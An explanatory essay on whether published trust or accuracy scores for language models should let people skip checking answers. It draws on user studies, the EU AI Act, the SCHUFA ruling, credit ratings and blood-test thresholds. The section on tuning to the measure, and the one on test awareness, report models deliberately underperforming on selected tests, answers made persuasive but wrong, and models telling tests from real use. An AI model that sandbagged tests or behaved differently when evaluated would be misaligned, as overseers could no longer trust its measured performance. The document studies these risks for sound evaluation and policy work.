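| Confidence figures | Best rule | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
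| Too high | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence scores that were consistently too high or too low. Participants shown inflated scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong claims at first and 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of the right ones. Reversed scores, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, were much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

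Feedback may explain why these participants learned to discount inflated figures and those of Sun and colleagues did not, but the task was also much easier. Li and Steyvers generated the figures from distributions in which a randomly chosen right claim had a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 99% of the time (except in the reversed group). For the real scores that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the rate is mostly 70% to 85%. With scores like those, even a person who learned the best rule would often be wrong, and learning it would take longer because so many rounds would contradict it.

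The dismissed worker gets no practice rounds. A clerk who handles hundreds of claims might get enough, but many months could pass before the tribunal decided them, and by then the provider might have changed the model. An organisation that keeps records of scores and outcomes could correct the scores once, before anyone sees them, so that each user doesn't have to learn by trial and error what 85% means.

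### Highlights that lead to a second look

A score is more useful when people can respond to it by checking. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people use a search tool that sometimes makes mistakes, first without any signal and then with one. Participants chose which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length, as if buying for a delivery business.

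In the first experiment, 90 people chose between vehicles in five pairs, using either ordinary web search or a tool based on GPT-3.5. A task took about 1.6 minutes with the language model and 3.4 with ordinary search. On four of the pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On this pair, 93% of people with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of people with the model.

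Of the 51 people who used the model on that pair, the 24 who received accurate information all chose correctly, and the 27 who received wrong information all chose wrongly. None of those 27 queried the model again about it. Participants afterwards rated the language model about as reliable as ordinary search.

In the second experiment, which added a signal of the model's confidence, 120 people used a tool to compare three pairs of vehicles. The tool was based on GPT-3, an older model whose token probabilities the researchers could see. One group saw a measurement highlighted in red if the model had given its number a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw the remaining measurements highlighted in green, and a third saw no highlights. On the last pair, where the tool's first response was likely to be wrong, 26% of people without highlights chose correctly, compared with 53% of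 those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colors.

Highlights at least doubled accuracy, but only from well below chance to roughly chance, which was 50% because there were two vehicles to choose from. People did respond to the red, but far from every time, and many apparently saw a red figure and used it anyway. On the last pair, people in the two highlight groups made 31 initial queries that asked for the whole comparison at once, and followed these with only 15 meaningful further queries. On the previous pair, where the figures were mostly right, there were 24 such initial queries and 5 meaningful follow-ups.

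Spatharioti and colleagues also made conditions unusually favourable by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last pair. The errors therefore tended to come with low confidence, and asking again produced the right figures. Outside the laboratory, a wrong figure may have a high probability and appear in green, and the experiment can't show whether green would make people less likely to catch it. Asking again also helps less when nobody has given the model the answer, as Tran's experiment showed.

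The usefulness of colour highlighting also depends on the score behind it. Spatharioti and colleagues describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and others on code written by a model, in which highlighting the parts that a programmer was likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability. A programmer wants to know where the code needs work, but a model can give a low probability to a variable's name when any name would do.

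The same paper summarises experiments by Kim and others in which a verbal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance, though the effect depended on the exact wording. Rathi and colleagues' results for Japanese and English readers suggest that it also depends on the language. A number looks the same in every language, but people may still misread it, as with the 85% figure.

### Numbers, colours and single words

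If a chatbot's page of legal advice contains twenty claims and two are wrong, a single score for the page doesn't show the reader where to look, and a score on every word may be too much to read. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees, that compared ways of showing scores for parts of an answer. The researchers left out whole-answer scores because users in earlier work by Vasconcelos and others had disliked them and found them unhelpful for locating errors.

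Participants saw a question, an answer with planted errors and a source text they could assume was accurate. The scores measured how well each part of the answer agreed with the source. One design coloured every part on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the parts that scored below a threshold, and a third added the numerical scores. Each design had two versions, one scoring whole phrases and the other mostly single words.

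In both experiments, people most liked the version that coloured every phrase. In the second, they ranked it clearly above the version that marked only low-scoring phrases, the closest of these designs to a gate. But a display that people prefer doesn't necessarily help them more. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, red highlights alone worked nearly as well as red and green together.

Numbers on single words did worst. In the second experiment, with answers about a medical or a workplace question, people rated the ease of judging an answer's accuracy at 3.57 out of 7 when they saw these numbers and 4.81 when they saw no scores. The workplace answer had 39 marked terms, compared with 10 in the first experiment, and Do and colleagues suggest that so many marks may have overwhelmed people.

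Scores also raised trust. In the first experiment, average trust in the AI rose from 2.63 out of 7 without scores to between 3.21 and 3.62 with them, even though about half of the answer was wrong. People who had noticed the errors may have given the AI credit for flagging them. Consistent with this, trust rose among participants who had first rated the answer's accuracy low and fell among the few who had rated it high. Do and colleagues suggest, based on this pattern, that scores might calibrate trust.

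Regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern. People who give an unusually high or low rating often give a more ordinary one the next time, and everyone saw the version without scores first. The scores were also always correct, because the researchers set them by hand in the first experiment and, in the second, compared the altered answer with a correct version, which a real tool would not have. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiments are useful for choosing a display but don't show whether it prevents mistakes.

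### Less trust but the same reliance

The highlights on vehicle measurements changed what people did but didn't significantly change how reliable they considered the tool. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, found the reverse. Their interface splits a chatbot's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer left out.

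Twenty-six researchers used both PaperTrail and an ordinary interface with source citations. With each, they asked a language model questions about papers and then edited text it had written. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail than after using the ordinary interface, but they did not rely on its text significantly less, and they were no more or less confident in their edited versions. Participants liked the idea of PaperTrail's detailed breakdown, but it cluttered the screen, and they had limited time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the model's text to avoid a demanding task.

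The result may partly reflect how the researchers measured reliance. They used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the original text into the edited version. This would be tiny if the dismissed worker corrected the only error that mattered in a letter, by changing "sixty days" to "twenty-one days", and large if she rewrote every sentence but left that error in place. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in behaviour. It still gives reason to doubt that lower trust is enough to change behaviour.

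General warnings raise the same problem. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see different information about the risks of using language models for health questions. One group of 116 saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" below example chats. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards, each with a risk, an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the response.

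Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the standard line. Cards that described risks specific to health lowered trust more than general cards did. Adding an explanation of how language models work had no clear further effect. The cards also made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

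The cards did not significantly change people's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot, which averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them. Zhou and colleagues had hoped that it would rise, but higher confidence isn't always an improvement, since among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models were the most confident. The cards were associated with lower confidence in people who knew little and higher confidence in people who knew more, which might be an improvement for both groups. This comes from an exploratory analysis that measured knowledge with two quiz questions, so it needs a proper test.

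Many participants commented that people should be careful or verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The dismissed worker could read every card and still not know to check the filing deadline on the tribunal's website. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone checked anything afterwards.

The study also can't show the effect of the line "AI can make mistakes" by itself, since everyone in the comparison group saw it. A 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson comes closer. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, it found that a simple disclaimer that stays on the screen can be effective. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also reduced overreliance, but often took more time and did not reliably lead to appropriate reliance.

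### Labels and certificates for a whole system

Sun, Spatharioti, Do and their colleagues displayed signals about individual answers or parts of them. A published system score is more like a certificate, because it is the same for every answer and people usually see it before they use the product. Zhou and colleagues briefly describe two experiments from 2026 on labels of this kind. Pfeuffer found that trustworthiness labels increased people's trust in AI products and their intention to use them, and that the effects depended on how much people knew about AI. Wischnewski and others found that certification raised trust before people used a system and reduced their vigilance, although their experience with the system also mattered.

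A gate is meant to make people less vigilant about the answers that pass, but this also lets through errors they would have caught at a glance, as in the earlier worked example.

The experiment on fake hotel reviews had more encouraging results for showing people an AI's overall accuracy, but mostly because the figure gave them a reason to defer to an AI that was better at the task than they were. Such a figure is less useful to someone who can look up the right answer and has to decide when to do so.

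### What a realistic highlight might achieve

Showing people a signal helped most in the experiment with vehicle measurements. Errors there tended to have low scores, the colour marked the doubtful number itself, and participants could correct it with one more query. A highlight on a chatbot's legal answers would meet these conditions less well, but might still be useful.

Suppose a chatbot highlights the answers that the semantic-entropy gate held back in the earlier example. It would highlight 221 of 1,000 answers, including about 31 of the 50 wrong ones. If people check about half of the highlighted answers, roughly the rate of follow-up queries on the last pair of vehicles, and find 90% of the errors in the answers they check, they would catch about 14 errors with 110 checks. They would catch about 5 by checking the same number of randomly chosen answers.

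With the highlight, people therefore catch almost three times as many errors per check, but 36 errors remain. If they had to check every highlighted answer, they would catch about 28 errors and leave 22. That difference is the reason to require checks instead of only displaying the highlight, though this would take twice as many checks.

Even checking half may be optimistic. Here 190 of the 221 highlighted answers would be right, whereas on the last pair of vehicles a red figure was a good sign of an error. A clerk who checked six or seven highlighted answers would typically find one mistake, and after a few weeks she might stop checking.

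## Laws and markets that already tie decisions to published scores

A law can require the clerk to make the check, whereas a highlight leaves the clerk free to skip it. The proposed gate has several partial precedents. The European Union will soon require some AI providers to declare how accurate their systems are, and its highest court has ruled on how lenders use credit scores. For decades, US regulators used published ratings to determine which bonds a bank could hold. Doctors use published test figures to decide which patients can go without a scan.

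### Declared accuracy in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A general chatbot that the dismissed worker consults at home would probably not count as high-risk.

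Under *Article 13* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system's instructions for use must state the accuracy that deployers can expect, how the provider measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For example, the instructions for a hiring tool might report its error rate and warn that it does worse on translated CVs. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, relates this level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. What counts as appropriate was still unclear in 2025, when the think tank CERRE examined it in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*.

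A declared accuracy figure resembles a published system score. For many high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit assessment, the provider must also add the instructions for use to a public EU database. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, so a more accurate system might need less of it, but no level of accuracy allows unchecked use.

Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until two competent people have separately confirmed it, however accurate the system is. As with panels of model graders, the second reviewer adds less protection if both mistake the same lookalike for the person sought. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate.

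Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls only on providers, even though the bias arises among the deployer's staff and partly from working conditions the provider doesn't control. It would also be hard to prove that an overseer deferred to the system out of bias, because many decisions have no known right answer to compare with. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives reason to doubt that awareness would help much.

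None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

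### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to say which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

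Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

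The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful unless a contract makes them necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

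Suppose a welfare office uses a model to assess benefit claims and sends out any refusal with a trust score of at least 0.95 without review. No person is involved in those refusals, so Article 22 would probably apply even without the SCHUFA judgment. The judgment matters if an outside company assesses the claims and a clerk at the office signs whatever the company recommends. The company might then count as making the decisions itself, at least if it is responsible for processing the claimants' data, as SCHUFA was for OQ's.

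Producing the trust score might also count as a decision, but this is less clear. SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person, while a trust score estimates whether an output is right. But if the trust score determines whether anyone reviews the refusal of a claim, a court might treat it as part of the decision about the claimant. The office might then have to explain how the score works, which would be difficult if the vendor kept the formula secret.

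Article 22 has no exception for accurate systems, so a trust score of 0.999 would not make an automated refusal lawful. If the office sent 10,000 refusals and 99.9% were right, ten would be wrong, and those claimants would still need a way to contest them. The dismissed worker who asks a chatbot about her own deadline is in a different position, because she decides for herself what to do with the answer.

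The July 2026 regulation did not amend Article 22, but the Commission had proposed separate changes to the GDPR in November 2025. The judgment interprets the article as it stood in 2023, so an office planning such a gate should check the current wording before relying on the judgment.

### Credit ratings as a condition for holding bonds

A credit rating is a published grade, such as AAA or BB, for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1936, US regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred banks to the rating agencies' manuals to identify them. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings to set how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. Other rules used ratings to limit what money-market funds and insurers could hold.

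These rules worked much like a gate based on a published system score, since only a bond with a high enough rating qualified. They also made a high rating valuable to the seller, even if the rating was inaccurate. From the early 1970s, the main agencies increasingly charged bond issuers instead of the investors who used the ratings. An issuer that expected a poor rating from one agency could take its business to another.

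Before 2007, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments. The safest claims lost money only if a large share of the loans failed, and rating agencies gave many of these their top rating. The ratings depended heavily on how likely the loans were to fail together.

Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its safest claim loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss on that claim is less than one in ten million. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump, in which each loan has a 32% chance of default, compared with 2% otherwise. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the safest claim now has about a one-in-ten chance of losing money, so a rating based on the first calculation would greatly understate the risk.

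House prices fell across the United States, and in 2007 and 2008 the rating agencies downgraded many mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Some investors were allowed to hold only highly rated assets, so the downgrades pushed many of them to sell at the same time.

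The rules can't be the whole explanation, because ratings of ordinary corporate bonds were subject to similar rules and proved much more reliable. Agencies had decades of experience with corporate defaults but little with the newer mortgage securities. The rules still spread the damage by making many institutions depend on the same few opinions.

In 2010, section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required US federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute their own standards of creditworthiness. Under the standard that the main regulator of national banks adopted in 2012, a bank must determine for itself whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. It may still consult a rating but can no longer rely on one alone.

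### A blood test that spares people a scan

Doctors use a blood test for D-dimer, a substance released when clots break down, to help decide who needs a scan for a clot in the lungs. They first estimate the patient's risk from symptoms and medical history. If the risk is not high and the D-dimer level is below a set threshold, guidelines allow them to skip the scan. This is close to a trust score threshold, because doctors can omit a check based partly on a number, even though missing a clot could be fatal.

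Two published figures help show when this is safe. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose the D-dimer test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients in each of two groups.

| | 10% have a clot | 50% have a clot |
|---|---:|---:|
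| Negative test | 365 | 225 |
| Clots missed | 5 | 25 |
| Negative tests that are wrong | 1.4% | 11.1% |

The test is equally good in both groups, but a negative result is about eight times as likely to be wrong in the second. Doctors therefore estimate the risk first and scan high-risk patients whatever their D-dimer level. Using one trust-score threshold for every question omits the initial estimate of risk.

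The test also produces many false stops. In the first group, 540 of the 900 people without a clot test positive and still need a scan. These extra scans may be worthwhile because a missed clot can kill and 365 people still avoid a scan.

### Why the test works better than the ratings did

| | Mortgage ratings | D-dimer test | Language-model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | Rating agencies | Manufacturers and hospital researchers | Providers, testing companies and academics |
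| Who pays | Mostly issuers | Manufacturers, hospitals and public funders | Varies |
| When errors become known | Often after years | Usually within months | Sometimes never |
| How fast the rated thing changes | New products appeared quickly | Slowly | Within months |

Who pays for a score probably matters less when its errors become known quickly. The manufacturer of a blood-clot test has a reason to exaggerate how well it works, but researchers check it by following patients for about three months after a negative result and counting the clots that appear. By contrast, few mortgage securities failed while house prices were rising, so a generous rating could look as good as a careful one for years.

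A gate for language models makes this problem worse. Nobody checks the answers that pass, so the errors that matter most for setting the threshold may stay hidden. Lenders face the reverse problem, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Checking a random sample of passed answers, as suggested for the union's software, would help reveal the hidden errors, as following patients does for the blood test.

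The comparison with a blood test is weakest on scope, because the D-dimer test answers one narrow question while a language model answers many kinds of question. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that an authorisation should cover a specific use of a model rather than the model in general. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly.

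Konrad and colleagues also propose six conditions for authorising a use: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring after release, an accountable organisation, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. A deployment that fails any one condition fails overall. This avoids the problem with Artificial Analysis's index, where a better coding score can cancel out a higher hallucination rate. But a deployment can formally meet a condition without the safeguard working in practice.

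Unlike a blood test, a language model can also behave differently when someone is testing it. In an experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This is a reason to measure accuracy in real use as well, although it doesn't show that the model answered differently in tests.

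Medicine doesn't always do this for AI either. A review cited in the same paper found that only 9.0% of documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration described a prospective study of performance after release. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA says that responsibility for proving claims about an AI system should continue throughout the system's lifecycle. NTIA considers independent certification useful for some systems but impractical to require for all.

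Language models can be scored faster than bonds or blood tests. A researcher can put thousands of legal questions to a chatbot in a day and compare its answers with the statutes, without waiting years for a bond to default or months for a patient to develop a clot. The union could test a new version of the model on past claims before using it, as long as enough of those claims were like the ones the union expected to handle.

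## The arguments for and against a published-score threshold

The D-dimer rule works because it covers one narrow question, takes the patient's risk into account, and has researchers looking for the clots it missed. A rule for language models could copy these features. In its strongest form, it would have five parts:

1. Each score covers one kind of task, such as finding time limits in employment law, and not a whole chatbot.
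2. An outside body measures it with questions that the provider has not seen, and publishes it with a margin of error.
3. The score expires when the provider changes the model.
4. The threshold rises with the harm that an error would do.
5. Anyone who wants to use an answer below the threshold in a consequential decision must first check it against something other than the model.

Suppose the outside body asks a chatbot 2,000 questions about time limits, and the chatbot gets 20 wrong. Its measured accuracy is 99%, but part of that may be luck, so the body publishes the lower end of the margin of error, about 98.5%. If a check takes five minutes and finds 90% of errors, a user can skip it when an error would lose them less than about 370 minutes. A clerk who only wants to decide which client to call first could use the answer unchecked. The dismissed worker, for whom a missed deadline is equivalent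 to losing 2,000 minutes, would still have to check the answer on the tribunal's website.

### Who has proposed parts of the rule

Nobody seems to have published the whole rule, but several works contain parts of it. *Measurable Trust* (2024) proposes research into a globally accepted but context-specific "trustworthiness score" for AI systems. The score would draw on expert assessments, ethical considerations and users' behaviour, such as how readily they accept a system's output.

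A score used to decide when people may skip checks should measure how often the answers are right. Counting how often users accept the answers would be a mistake, because participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed most of the assistant's wrong answers. A persuasive but unreliable chatbot could therefore get a high score.

The idea that higher stakes call for a higher score appears in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft for NIST, the US standards agency. The draft models how much a user trusts a system, based on nine characteristics such as accuracy, safety and privacy. The model multiplies each characteristic's importance in the situation by its measured value, then divides by the perceived risk. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023.

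Dividing accuracy by risk correctly raises the required accuracy as risk grows, but it would make a poor threshold for acting on outputs unchecked. If an accuracy of 0.9 is enough at one level of risk, the same result at twice the risk would take an accuracy of 1.8, which is impossible. In the threshold formula, doubling the loss halves the tolerable error rate, so the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Stanton and Jensen offered their equations only to illustrate how users perceive a system, and left open how to measure risk.

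In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) proposes a scheme for hospitals in which vendors make explicit promises about an AI system's performance. The health system would verify the evidence every year, and again whenever the model or the mix of patients changed, and could suspend the product if performance fell materially below the level at approval. This would catch a decline, but someone must still decide what level is good enough for approval, and Kelly says many of the measures have no accepted threshold. He designed the scheme mainly for models that classify patients, and suggests it might later suit language models.

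Konrad and colleagues set six conditions for authorising a use, which include independent checks, a defined domain and a way to withdraw permission. These conditions come closest to the whole proposal, but they would determine whether an organisation may deploy a system, not whether a user may skip checking its answers. Meeting all six allows a system to be considered for use but doesn't require anyone to use it.

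Vendors such as Cleanlab already sell software that sends answers with low trust scores to a person. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes a tool that would let anyone look up how reliable a person's or organisation's past statements on a topic have been, with warnings on bad records.

### The case for a threshold

People already skip checks, and without a measure of accuracy they have little to judge an answer by except how it reads. A published score would give them better evidence. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the makers of many consumer products must disclose risks, while AI companies largely choose what to reveal. Ibrahim and colleagues want simplified summaries of how well a model is likely to perform, and argue that regulators can't write effective rules about overreliance without precise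 measures of when and where it occurs.

Scores can also direct limited checking time to the answers most likely to be wrong. *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* (Athalye, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports Cleanlab's own tests on GPT-4, an old model. Checking the lowest-scored 20% of its answers to elementary arithmetic problems brought the error rate close to zero. GPT-4 got about 9% of these problems wrong, so nearly half of those checks would have found an error. Ranking the answers by token probability would have required checking nearly 40% of them for the same result, and ranking them by the model's own ratings would have required checking about 90%.

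The same score worked much less well on medical diagnosis, where its AUROC was 0.711, against 0.973 on arithmetic. GPT-4 got about a third of the diagnoses wrong. If the scores for right and wrong diagnoses follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that held back 20% of the right diagnoses would only reduce the error rate among the diagnoses it let through to about 24%. The savings on arithmetic are therefore no evidence that a hospital could make similar savings.

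Providers would also have a reason to compete on accuracy, because a higher score would allow more uses. The table shows how much an error can cost before a five-minute check that finds 90% of errors becomes worthwhile.

| Published accuracy | Largest loss for unchecked use |
|---|---:|
| 90% | 56 minutes |
| 97% | 185 minutes |
| 99% | 556 minutes |
| 99.9% | 5,556 minutes |

A single pass mark of 97% would reward a provider for moving from 96.9% to 97% but not for moving from 97% to 99%. If the threshold depended on the stakes, moving from 97% to 99% would triple the largest potential loss at which people may skip the check.

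A threshold in software is also a rule that an auditor can test. *LabourCrew* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that answers questions about labour law and releases a claim only if the claim's trust score is high enough. One component checks that each citation exists and that the quotation is exact, and another looks for missing or contradictory evidence. The system sets its threshold using *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that limits how often errors get through.

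In the simplest version of the method, people label *n* past claims as faithful or unfaithful to the evidence. The program then finds the most permissive threshold for which

(*w* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *w* is the number of unfaithful claims that the threshold would have released, and *α* is the highest acceptable rate. With 999 past claims and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine. If new claims come from the same mix as the old ones, the expected rate stays within the limit. When a language model instead labelled claims directly as trustworthy or not, unfaithful claims got through more often than the limit allowed.

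The limit on wrong releases may be less strict than it looks. If it is measured as a share of all claims, and the gate releases only one claim in ten, a 1% limit still allows 10% of the released claims to be wrong. A claim can also match its source and still be wrong if the source is an outdated statute. But an auditor can find these problems because the rule is explicit, which would not be possible if a clerk had simply judged that an answer looked fine.

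A stated figure also lets customers hold a provider to its claim. Suppose a provider claims an accuracy of 97% and the union checks 200 randomly chosen answers. If the claim is true, the union should expect about six errors, and it would find 11 or more less than 5% of the time. Finding that many would therefore give it good grounds for a complaint.

### Whether a system score applies to this answer

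The chatbot's score for time limits is only indirect evidence that "sixty days" is wrong in the worker's case. Narrower domains would make the score better evidence but would take more testing. For the filing deadline, a model would have to answer about 1,080 questions in a row correctly, as calculated earlier. Even a model that is wrong once in 1,000 questions would pass only about a third of the time. A larger test could allow a few errors, but with 200 domains, even the shorter test would require 216,000 questions for every new version.

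Someone must also decide which domain a question belongs to. Konrad and colleagues propose publishing the share of real queries that fall inside the authorised domain, which would show if people mostly use a chatbot for something else. That figure wouldn't identify individual questions that look ordinary but fall outside the domain, such as one from a worker whose contract is governed by another country's law.

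The best reply to the objection is to use both kinds of score. Suppose an answer-level score flags 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. About 98% of the unflagged answers are then right in a domain where the chatbot is right 97% of the time, but only about 88% are in a domain where it is right 80% of the time. An unflagged answer therefore means little until the user knows how often the chatbot is wrong in that domain, just as a negative D-dimer test means little without an estimate of the patient's risk of a blood clot. The objection is a good reason to reject a single score for a whole chatbot, but a much weaker reason to reject separate scores for separate tasks.

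### Tuning to the measure

If a high score is valuable, providers will try to raise it, and some ways of doing so don't make answers more accurate. For example, a provider can train a model on the test questions or have it decline hard ones. Konrad and colleagues cite research showing two other risks. Developers can prompt or train a model to do worse on selected tests, so a model's test results may not match its behaviour elsewhere. Training on human ratings can make wrong answers more convincing to the people who rate them, which is another reason to keep user acceptance out of the score.

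A provider can even raise its published score through luck alone. Suppose it submits 20 versions of a model, each right 97% of the time, and the tester asks each version 500 questions. The best version will typically score about 98.4%. If the provider publishes only that result, the apparent error rate falls by almost half.

Testers can prevent much of this by limiting the number of submissions, retesting the winner on new questions and keeping the questions secret. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of whether models stick to ecologically sound decisions under pressure, withheld its test prompts for this reason, while acknowledging that secrecy makes the results harder to reproduce. Konrad and colleagues suggest publishing the test software, the marking rules and the types of failure, but not the sensitive questions. Outsiders could then criticise the method, but would still have to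 trust the tester to choose fair questions. It also matters who pays the tester, as it does with credit ratings.

Some tuning is harmless, though. If the test is a fair sample of the questions that workers ask about time limits, a provider that trains its model to answer such questions well has improved the product. Tuning becomes a problem when the test differs from real use. A regular audit of real answers that passed the threshold would measure that difference directly, and a provider would find it much harder to tune a model to questions that nobody has asked yet.

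### How people respond to passes and stops

Users could stop thinking critically about an output once its score passes the threshold, and people who build reliability scores share this worry. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) presents indicators of unusual and possibly wrong outputs, and warns that missed errors may create false confidence. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which develops a score for model judges' verdicts, says that in high-stakes settings the scores should help people decide what to review first, not drive fully automated decisions.

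Under this advice, people would use trust scores to direct their checks, but not to justify skipping any. However, an office without time to check everything will act on some answers unchecked, whether or not a rule permits it. Setting a threshold at least requires someone to state how many errors among those answers are acceptable.

Software could also mark only the answers that need a check, so that clerks never see a reassuring green tick on the rest. That would probably help at first, but after a few weeks clerks might learn that no mark means a pass. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore assume, as in the worked gate, that clerks will stop catching errors at a glance in the answers that pass, until an office has evidence that they still catch them.

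False stops have the opposite effect, because people who keep checking correct answers may start to bypass the gate. One remedy is to make each check quicker. If the chatbot displayed the relevant section of the statute whenever it stopped an answer, a check might take one minute instead of five. For an error that would lose the user 100 minutes, the threshold would rise from 0.944 to 0.989 and the gate would stop more answers, because a quick check is worth doing even when an error is unlikely.

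This reply works only where outputs can be checked quickly. If a check takes an hour and the score is as weak as the one for diagnoses, a clinic will either do a lot of unnecessary checking or ignore the threshold. An office could let people override the threshold if they record a reason, which would at least show how often they do so.

### Who sets the stakes

The body that publishes a score doesn't know whether someone is asking about a deadline out of curiosity or because she is about to file a claim. It doesn't need to know if it publishes the accuracy and lets users, who do know, work out their own thresholds with something like the table above.

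But users may misjudge the stakes. The dismissed worker might assume that a tribunal will forgive a late claim, and a clerk may count his own loss but not the client's. Public bodies could guard against both mistakes by setting a minimum threshold for each kind of decision, which users could raise for themselves. The minimum could be 0.997, for example, for any date that could end a legal claim.

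A trust score threshold should be based on how much work checking takes and how much harm errors would do, not on convention. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) criticises AI researchers for borrowing a scale that calls agreement between two raters "substantial" above 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scale comes from behavioural research with human raters, and according to the paper, there is no reason to give it special authority for AI. The paper proposes different levels for different domains. A trust score threshold of 0.95 chosen because the number is familiar would have the same weakness.

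### When the score becomes an excuse

If a wrong answer does harm, the clerk who acted on it could say that the score met the threshold, the employer could say that the clerk followed the rule, and the provider could say that it never promised perfection. Carson and colleagues argue that AI companies already market their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for failures. A published score might give these companies another way to disclaim responsibility.

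It can also be unclear who is responsible when a person formally makes the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, within certain limits and with certain cautions. The judge remained responsible for the sentence. But Konrad and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the tool's secrecy, and that in one later study COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than a model using two facts about each person.

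Supporters of a threshold can reply that a stated figure makes responsibility clearer, since the union can show when a provider's accuracy is below 97%. But the worker can't show this from one wrong answer, because a model that is right 97% of the time is still wrong about 30 times in 1,000. If 1,000 users each rely on one answer from a model that met the threshold, about 30 may be harmed even though nobody broke the rule.

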